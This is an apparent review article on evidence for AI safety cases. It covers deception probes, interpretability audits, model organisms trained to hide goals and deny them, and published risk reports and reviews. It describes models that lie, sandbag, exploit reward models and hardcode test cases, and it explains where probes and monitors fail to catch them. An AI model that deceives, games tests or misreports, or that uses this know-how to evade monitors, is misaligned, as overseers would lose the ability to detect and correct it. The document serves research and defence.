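To make the claim in the top row, a developer needs a complete list of parts, evidence that each part does the same job everywhere, and a limit on how groups of parts can interact. The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because any capable coding agent has the parts for tampering. The developer would have to show that nothing connects those parts to a motive or a trigger. Sharkey and colleagues expect a related difficulty in distinguishing features that only recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it.

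To limit a claim to a scope, the developer has to refuse requests outside the boundary or pass them to a person. Then c is 1 inside the boundary, so the term for the unexplained share disappears. This restriction makes the product less useful.

If parts are not reusable, c stays close to zero and internal evidence can't set a limit on the total. It may still be worth having, because it can fail for different reasons from behavioural tests. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that a model has a severe hidden flaw at 10%, then obtains three reassuring results, each three times as likely if the flaw is absent. If the results are independent, the chance falls to 0.4%. If all three come from tests that the model could recognise in the same way, they may count for little more than one result, which would lower the chance only to about 3.6%. Replacing one of them with evidence from the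 model's activations would make the set more independent, even if the developer couldn't explain anything else the model does.

Current evidence puts frontier models in the bottom row for most purposes, because researchers have found reusable parts for only a few kinds of task. Barez and colleagues take a compatible view and would use interpretability as one layer of defence among several. They add that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, an assumption that researchers have largely not tested.

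Seth and Sankarapu (2026) write in *Position* that governance frameworks adopted between 2019 and early 2026 call for reviewable evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. They argue that behavioural tests cannot provide this evidence. Interpretability cannot yet provide it either, so a regulator who insisted on it would for now get a claim that the evidence does not fully support.

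### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published the longest series of documents that resemble a safety case for misalignment. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk from the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". The work took about six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Bowman explains that the team called it a "risk report" because other industries expect a safety case to rest on decades of failure statistics, which AI does not have. No decision depended on the result, since Claude Opus 4, the main model covered, fell below the capability level at which company policy would require such a report.

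The team had planned to argue separately that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that the company would catch it. Bowman says none of these arguments was strong enough alone. The argument about intent came close, but the team could not rule out rare failures in which an unusual context makes the model act out of character. The report instead listed nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as the model stealing its own weights or tampering with safety research. It argued against each one with a few dozen smaller claims.

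Interpretability plays a small part in this account. Bowman mentions it as one possible source of evidence about intent, and says that writing the report showed how a method the company had not been prioritising could greatly strengthen part of the case. Much of the work went into finding out who would notice if the model did something strange and how quickly they would respond.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, used a tidier structure. It argued from experience with earlier models and from an alignment assessment, then added that the model could not undermine that assessment, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks. This last argument weakens as models become more capable. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis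 in places.

The stated risk has since gone up. In April, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", as *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* recounts. The August report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". It covers Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2, which seems to be more powerful and which Anthropic does not plan to release, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026). The September system card for Mythos 5.1 kept that rating, and the November card for Mythos 5.2 presented its assessment as changes to the earlier one.

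The August report is the best place to see how much depends on internal evidence. Anthropic makes eight claims about misalignment, and none of them is about the model's internals. Interpretability matters most to the third, that severe misalignment of an unknown kind, present in all contexts, is very unlikely. Four arguments support it:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
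- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models went through is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Internal evidence is used mainly in the alignment assessment, alongside a good deal of behavioural testing. If all the internal evidence turned out to be worthless, three of the four arguments would still hold and the fourth would be weaker. The internal evidence is therefore supporting evidence, as in the bottom row of the table above.

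Each of the four arguments is stated less strongly than the conclusion, so the conclusion depends on their combined support and on how independent they are. Experience with earlier models came largely from observing their behaviour, as does much of the alignment assessment. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could therefore weaken both arguments. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

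Outside reviewers have not always been able to check this kind of reasoning in depth. For the pilot, METR saw an unredacted version and could ask many parts of the company for information. It agreed with the conclusion but disputed some details. For the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version, and they call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. Outsiders had less access than in 2025, even though the stated risk was higher. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

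### An outside review of DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind used the argument from inability for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its safety case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as good at stealth as the most skilled humans and also understood its own situation. It then uses behavioural tests to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by a team of six, which took about four person-months. The reviewers praised the safety case's clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found problems in all four of its parts.

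The objective was incomplete because the case never defined severe harm. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The scope was "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case when deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

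The reviewers' most fundamental objection is that severe harm may not require much stealth. They cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 when an erroneous software deployment sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and both events were accidents, so neither shows that a saboteur would have got past the same controls. But they do show that one change accepted under ordinary oversight can be enough to cause great damage. If so, a model might cause severe harm without the level of stealth that DeepMind tested for, and passing the tests would not establish safety.

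The evidence consisted largely of behavioural evaluations, and interpretability could have helped by checking whether the model was hiding its abilities. It would not have fixed the missing definition, the vague scope or the disputed premise. Even with a complete map of Gemini's mechanisms, someone would still have to decide how much harm counts as severe and how much harm a single bad change could do.

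The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which treats a case as adequate only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. They list these doubts, called "defeaters", and attach each to the claim it threatens. For a claim that depends on a circuit, the defeaters would include a second pathway to the same behaviour, a change in the circuit's role between contexts, and interactions outside the circuit. An auditor can check for each of these even when nobody can quantify coverage.

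A safety case can appear to withstand all of this even if the people who rely on it do not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that time pressure and AI-written documents make this more likely. They propose that the person who approves a deployment write a statement of what they understand, along with tests of whether they can explain the argument, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The statement would also record what the person does not understand and whether it matters. The team worked through the method using a fictional robotics company but did not try the tests on anyone.

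They also ask for a list of the simplifications in a safety case, with reasons why each is "true enough" for the decision. A circuit diagram is one such simplification. A diagram that leaves out a fifth of a behaviour may be true enough for deciding where to look for a bug, but not for claiming that there is no bug.

### Eight requirements, two of them unmet

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, lists eight requirements for an audit based on mechanisms. Experts in a field such as medicine or law would define the safety properties. Technical auditors would locate and validate the relevant circuits, then translate the explanations into terms the experts can use, with an estimate of coverage. After the model is corrected, the auditors would check that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

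The paper finds that current methods fail two of the requirements. They cannot locate circuits automatically at the scale of a large model, and they cannot both translate explanations faithfully into the experts' concepts and show how much of the behaviour the translation covers.

Reusable parts would help auditors locate circuits, since they could find a part once and look for it again in other tasks. They would help less with translation. A hospital might want to know whether a patient's insurance status ever affects a model's diagnosis. Reporting that three attention heads copy items from a list would not answer that question, even if the model used those heads in many tasks. The auditor would have to trace how information about insurance can reach the diagnosis, and say for what share of patients that account holds. That share is the c in the risk bound, and until auditors can measure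 it, they can't use the bound to support a claim about a real model.

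## Whether deception can be detected without explaining everything else

Auditors may be able to watch for one kind of behaviour even if they cannot say how much of a model they have explained. Deception is the most important kind to watch for, because a model that deceives its overseers undermines much of the other evidence about it. Some researchers hope to detect deception directly from a model's activations, without having to explain the rest of the model.

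### The bottleneck argument

The case for this has four premises:

1. To deceive someone, a model has to keep what it takes to be true apart from what the listener is supposed to believe.
2. It does this with the same computation every time, whatever the deception is about.
3. That computation leaves a trace in the activations, which is absent when the model is honest.
4. Researchers can learn to recognise the trace from examples of deception that they already have.

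If all four conditions hold, every deceptive plan passes through one bottleneck. A monitor placed there would work without a map of the other circuits, even if every other task had its own mechanism.

The second premise amounts to the claim that deception depends on a primitive. Researchers can test this claim as they would for any other candidate primitive, by checking whether a detector built from one kind of deception works on another. If each kind has its own mechanism, auditors need a detector for each. They would then have to list kinds of deception instead of tasks, and the list could still omit the kind that matters.

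Some cases fall outside the first premise. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. They point out that a model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. The model does not keep two versions of the facts apart in either case. People can also deceive with true statements, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that many probes called deception probes are in effect trained to detect lies.

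The third premise may also be false. A model writing a novel or playing a villain produces many statements that it does not take to be true. If it produces them with the same computation it uses for deception, a monitor will flag harmless text.

### How to train a deception probe

The usual detector is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, build on a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has four steps:

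1. Write two instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, the other a deceptive person.
2. After each instruction, enter the same factual sentence as the model's reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
3. Record the residual stream at one layer for each token of the reply except the last five. The recording stops before the word that makes the sentence true or false, so the probe can't rely on that word.
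4. Fit a vector of weights w and a constant b so that σ(w · h + b) is close to 1 after the deceptive instruction and close to 0 after the honest one.

Here h is the recorded activation, and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To score a new response, the researchers average over its tokens. A monitor would raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. This takes far less computation than having a second model read the response.

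Researchers usually report a probe's AUC, the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers above lies. AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a response, so it does not measure how many lies a monitor would catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

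Natarajan and colleagues recount that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe only on simple facts, yet its AUC exceeded 0.96 on scenarios such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming in safety tests. The original paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues later found that the published code did not set the threshold the way the paper described. With the threshold corrected, the share caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

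The probe also fired on some completely honest responses. Follow-up work found that probes of this design often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly detect any text that isn't a plain statement of fact. This is a problem for the third premise, because a trace that also appears in fiction is not specific to deception.

### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether choosing better instructions would solve this. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and each other factor for less than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. Changing the subject of the facts made little difference, and the researchers took this to suggest that probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a lie.

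They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment and forgery, and compared probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses.

| Probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 on average |
| Best single probe, chosen on a small validation sample | 0.721 on average |
| Best of the 16 kinds for each dataset, chosen after the fact | 0.797 on average |
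| Probe trained on part of the same dataset | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

No single probe did much better overall than the original. The original probe's AUC ranged from 0.374 on a dataset where the model lied under pressure about facts it knew to 0.984 on one where the prompt explicitly asked it to lie. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the first dataset. The original probe also mistakenly flagged as deceptive a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson who was supposed to protect the company's reputation.

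The third row is optimistic, because some of the lead of the best of many probes on a dataset will be due to luck. To measure this, the researchers chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so a large part of the advantage is real. Picking the right probe in advance is harder. On artificial datasets with one known kind of deception each, the matching probe beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three in only eight.

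The near-perfect scores in the last row offer little support for the bottleneck argument. An activation vector contains thousands of numbers, so some combination of them will usually separate two fairly small sets of responses, even if it only picks up differences in topic or wording. The argument holds only if some combination also works on other datasets.

Probe scores for six kinds of deception, including evasion, exaggeration and forgery, were strongly correlated, at 0.84 to 0.97. Most of the other kinds formed two looser groups, and one fit no group. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the model has a small number of directions for deceptive intent. An auditor could manage a small number of directions, but would need to be sure that none were missing.

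They recommend choosing probes to suit a specific threat. Training one probe on more varied instructions does not seem to help. When Cooney and colleagues tried this with the instructions from that study, median balanced accuracy across 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

### The same words, honest and dishonest

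A probe can also rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. No type of lie was the best training data for every test, and a mixture of all three was never the best. In the hardest test, models denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although they had shown elsewhere that they knew it. On Mistral Small 3.1, the standard linear probe had an AUC of about 0.13 on this test, meaning it scored the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie about 87% of the time. More complex probes did no better there. Features from a sparse autoencoder, tested on Gemma 2 27B, gave no consistent improvement over ordinary activations.

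Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents these denials in the opposite way from outright fabrications. Wording could also explain much of the result. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same test on Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every denial, without looking at any activations, would give an AUC of 0.916. A probe that happened to give denials low scores would get about 0.08, even if it had detected nothing about deception.

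Al Zami and colleagues removed the effect of wording by comparing lies and honest answers that both read "I do not know the answer." They tested role-play directions, calculated by subtracting a model's average activations when playing honest characters from its average activations when playing deceptive ones. On Llama, three such directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, while random directions reached 0.733, so the role-play directions had mostly been detecting wording.

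They also built a "knowledge direction". They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, followed each with the same scripted denial, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. This direction did better on answers with matching words:

| Model | AUC of the knowledge direction | AUC that 2.5% of random directions exceed |
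|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Gemma test had only 34 lies, too few to be conclusive. In all four models, the lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the questions' topics.

This result suggests an alternative to the bottleneck, because a false denial combines two simpler facts, that the model knows something and that it says it doesn't. If models represent the first fact and the monitor can read the second from the text, the monitor could detect this kind of lie even if lying had no signature of its own. But it would need the right way to read each kind of belief. In tests on models trained to hide that they knew the user's gender, a knowledge direction narrowly beat the random directions on Llama (0.861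 against 0.824) but scored well below them on Mistral (0.440 against 0.765).

### Lies that nobody asked for

Most probes learn from models that were told to deceive, but auditors are more worried about models that deceive without instructions. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports detectors with an AUC of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. These figures combine instructed and spontaneous deception. The detectors could tell instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly, but could barely tell spontaneous deception from truthful answers.

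Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, got better results with Llama 3.1 70B. A probe trained on spontaneous deception, where the prompt gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so, had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.89 on spontaneous deception, close to the 0.93 of a probe trained on spontaneous deception. But a probe trained on instructed deception to classify its type correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

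The directions for the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Identical directions would have a cosine of 1, and unrelated directions in this model about 0.01. The two settings therefore share a substantial component, but most of each direction is specific to its setting.

Luikham also intervened on the model, which a probe alone cannot do. Subtracting the direction for instructed fabrication turned 97% of the model's spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35% for random directions. This passes the transfer test used above for primitives. It is weaker evidence for a single bottleneck, because the most effective directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the two settings' directions were almost unrelated (cosines of 0.05 and 0.01 in the layer where Luikham reports them). The model may therefore have more than one route to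 deception. The study covers only this model, and a language model judged which answers were deceptive.

The strongest claim for a common signature comes from *Rift* (2026), which reports that a probe trained on the Qwen family of models also detected deception in the Phi-3 and SmolLM2 families. It also reports that the signature carried over between languages, and that this held when honest and deceptive prompts had the same length. But these lies, too, came from prompts that asked for them, so the results don't show whether spontaneous deception has the same signature.

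### Models trained to lie

A hidden goal that a model acquired in training would be harder to detect than a lie it was told to tell. To study this, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One group secretly assumed the user's gender, and another deliberately got mathematics questions wrong when they were in English. A denial counted as a lie only if the model acknowledged the truth in its written reasoning. The researchers had found little evidence that seven families of earlier model organisms held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

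Detectors worked better in more capable models when a prompt had asked for the lies. On the models trained to lie, the median balanced accuracy of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design fell from 0.85 to 0.52, little better than guessing. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

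Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) replied in October with *Telling FIBS*, which used much more training data. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled for statements that the model should know to be false. Most of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript, so nobody has to guess what the model believes. The researchers trained four kinds of probe, from averages of linear probes to a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens together.

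The researchers first tested the probes on agents that had a normal task and, in some runs, were also told to carry out a hidden second task. The best probes reached an AUC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger when the threshold allowed only 1% false alarms. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than the main text monitor did. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

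The probes were still improving with more data when the full training set was used. On most of the larger models, the four kinds of probe scored within 0.05 of one another, so adding data probably helped more than making the probes more complex. One exception was Kimi K3, where the more complex probes scored 0.98 and the simplest scored 0.89.

The test most relevant to an audit used eight model organisms, seven of them from the earlier study. Each denied either a hidden goal it had or one it did not have. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two trained to assume a gender, and 0.63 for the one that got mathematics wrong. Further checks, some with a tool that puts activations into words, suggested that this last model might not believe it had the goal. For comparison, the better probes in the earlier study had an AUC of 0.75 on that study's trained liars.

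This is a marked improvement, but it may not be entirely due to the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This simple method had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the most complex probe.

Their eighth model organism shows a further limit. It promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers and denied doing so, but behaved normally with users of the free service. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers but only 2% of the same denials made to free users, which is no better than chance. The researchers suggest that, when serving free users, the model does not believe it has the goal. A lie detector can catch only statements that the model disbelieves at the time, so it might also clear a sleeper agent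 whose trigger is absent.

### Ten lies in a million responses

Even an accurate probe will mostly raise false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a model gives a million responses, ten of which are deceptive, and the probe has a 1% false-alarm rate. It will flag about 10,000 of the 999,990 honest responses. If it also catches all ten lies, about one alarm in 1,000 is real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = r · p / (r · p + f · (1 − p)),

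where p is the share of responses that are deceptive, r is the share of those that the probe catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. With the corrected catch rate of 73.2%, the probe would catch about seven of the ten lies, and one alarm in about 1,370 would be real. At five minutes each, people would need over 800 hours to check the alarms.

Even if the probe caught every lie, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for half of its alarms to be real. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, a developer would need to test the probe on about 300,000 honest responses without an alarm. The responses would also have to resemble real use, because a probe that raises no false alarms on ordinary questions may still raise them on fiction.

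The absence of alarms can also mislead, because a probe that misses one lie may miss every lie of that kind. An auditor therefore can't treat each unflagged response as independent evidence of honesty. A probe that Al Zami and colleagues tested on Llama flagged none of the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge, although its AUC on them was 0.936. If a probe had a 5% chance of catching each lie independently, it would miss all 139 less than once in 1,000 attempts. The tested probe's threshold, which allowed 1% false alarms on ordinary instructions, was too high for this kind of lie. When the researchers set thresholds separately for each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model at a 1% false-alarm rate.

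### Reliability, and the case for several layers

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) argued that current research would not produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. Nanda, who led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind at the time, had previously believed that interpretability was a realistic route to such reliability. The usual reason for that belief is that a deceptive model can produce whatever output people want, but faking its internal processes would be much harder.

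Nanda replied that this holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Superposition and the errors of existing tools prevent confident conclusions even if a model is not trying to hide anything. Proving a negative is also very hard. Nanda's rough threshold for high reliability was a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He made one large exception for research done by great numbers of AI systems, because he could not predict what they might achieve.

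Readers disagreed about how much certainty an audit needs. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run that part alone and leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Another objected that the 99.9% would contain a long tail of heuristics that might combine to produce something unexpected. A third argued that developers need to know only whether the general level of deception is high and rising, or low and falling. That question would be much easier to answer, and even a probe with many false alarms could help, provided its error rates stayed the same from one model to the next.

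Deception probes may not stay reliable in unfamiliar situations or on new models. When a reader asked about the high accuracy of the first probes, Nanda answered that it would be a shock if probes gave more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. The best results of 2026 have not met that standard, because an AUC of 0.99 is not the same as 99% confidence in a verdict, and most of the studies trained new probes for each model. Nanda still values the method. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called probes simple, boring and effective.

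Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The "strong hope" is that a detector could support a claim that a safety case might rely on, such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider this far out of reach. The "weak hope", which they find plausible, is that detectors can be one auditing tool among several. A detector can be useful for that purpose even if it responds to misbehaviour in general, and it does not need a single signature for all deception.

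A second check would make the alarms in the example above much more useful. Suppose a text monitor reviews all 10,000 alarms, dismisses 99% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones. About 100 false alarms would remain, along with six or seven of the ten lies, so about one alarm in 16 would be real. People could check them all in a day or two. This works only if the text monitor does not make the same mistakes as the probe. If both misclassified fiction as deception, thousands of false alarms could remain. The text monitor also would not recover the lies the probe missed, because it reviews only the alarms.

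## Auditing for hidden behaviour without a map of circuits

A deception probe checks for something that researchers chose in advance. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour often does not know whether the model has a flaw or what it might be. Several newer tools help with this open-ended search without requiring a list of the model's circuits.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

One well-checked discovery can establish that a model secretly favours one country's interests. But showing that a model has no secret loyalties, as in a safety case, requires a search that would probably have found one if it existed.

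Whether a model reuses its parts matters little when an auditor is trying to show that it has a hidden behaviour. Suppose an auditor sees signs of a secret loyalty in the activations on one prompt, then writes new prompts that make the model act on it. The finding is still valid even if the model uses the mechanism behind that loyalty for nothing else. An auditor needs broader evidence to claim that a model has no hidden behaviour, because that claim also applies to all the prompts and activations they never examined.

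An unsuccessful search is still some evidence. Let p be the chance of a flaw before the audit, and s the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit raises no false alarms and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

If the chance p that a model has a hidden flaw is 10% before an audit, a clean result from an audit that detects 15% of such flaws lowers it only to 8.6%. A clean result lowers it to 4.5% if the audit detects 58% of flaws, and to about 0.1% if it detects 99%. Researchers estimate this detection rate, s, by planting flaws in models and counting how many an auditor finds.

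### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams investigate a model without telling them its hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise and rebuild the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The original was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploited flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. Researchers first trained it on fabricated documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The researchers used the other five to test whether it had learned the general goal or just a set of habits.

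One team could only prompt the model and read its output (black-box access), and it failed to find the model's hidden objective. The other three teams had white-box access to the model's internals and could also search its training data. All three found the objective without a map of the model's circuits.

However, the training data seems to have mattered as much as the interpretability tools. AI agents that later repeated the investigation succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data without the fabricated documents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, suggest that the first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text. If a flaw arises naturally, the training data may contain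 no such text.

The rebuilt model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, was harder to expose by prompting. When researchers in the original game had the model complete a third-person description of its own odd behaviour, 11.4% of samples mentioned reward-model biases. The rate for the rebuilt model was close to zero.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained without the fabricated documents, contained one promising feature. It was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, all planted biases. The model therefore seems to have one part that many different habits share. But in ordinary text the feature responded mostly to technical subjects such as chemistry, so a label based on that text would not have alerted anyone. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues already knew what had been planted when they found the feature, and they are unsure whether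 it would have helped a team that didn't.

### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

A human team cannot repeat an auditing game once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing reward functions with exploitable weaknesses. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with 40,000 documents describing it.

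They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways. One trained the model to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the other, KTO, also penalised confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March that, before this step, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts. After KTO, they confessed on about 2%.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This is generous, since a real auditor would have to check all ten.

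White-box tools helped on the easiest models only:

| How the flaw was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Almost none, at about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

The best tools were black-box tools that used a second model to write many varied prompts for the agent. Across all 56 models, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best of these tools, which had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format. But these gains came mostly from models trained on documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

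White-box tools sometimes helped. One model argued against AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features about AI governance, asked about policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. Two of the black-box tools did better, with 15 successful runs each. Another model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated other users normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour. The agent found it with a tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

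The agent was part of the problem. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the flaw. A stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence.

Some tools also produced false evidence of hidden behaviour. When the agent used a vector meant to make models more honest, the models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. An auditor should therefore check that the model shows the behaviour before treating a confession as a discovery.

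Repeating the audit would help less with some flaws than with others, because the agent's chance of success depends heavily on the flaw. It found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but almost always missed some other flaws. If each run with chat alone had an independent 35.5% chance of success, ten runs would find a flaw 99% of the time. Since the chance varies so much, an auditor whose ten runs find nothing may have a model with a flaw that the agent almost always misses.

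### Putting activations into words

Most white-box tools produce lists of features or scores that someone still has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It uses two further models and works as follows:

1. Researchers run the model under study on a text and record its activation h at one token, in one layer.
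2. A verbaliser, which starts as a copy of that model, receives h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. A reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the model's earlier layers, reads only those paragraphs and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser when ĥ is close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer.

The score is the share of the variation in activations that survives this round trip:

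score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions lose between a fifth and two fifths of the variation. An auditor cannot tell from the score whether the lost part matters.

This procedure doesn't directly reward true or even readable text, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by another model, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. To check for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered descriptions, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning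 of the words.

The descriptions also have some causal connection to behaviour. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

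Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test of the method on the Claude 3.5 Haiku model from the auditing game. An AI auditor using the method identified the hidden motivation in 12–15% of runs without access to the training data. Auditors with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, for example, showed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea of exploiting a reward model.

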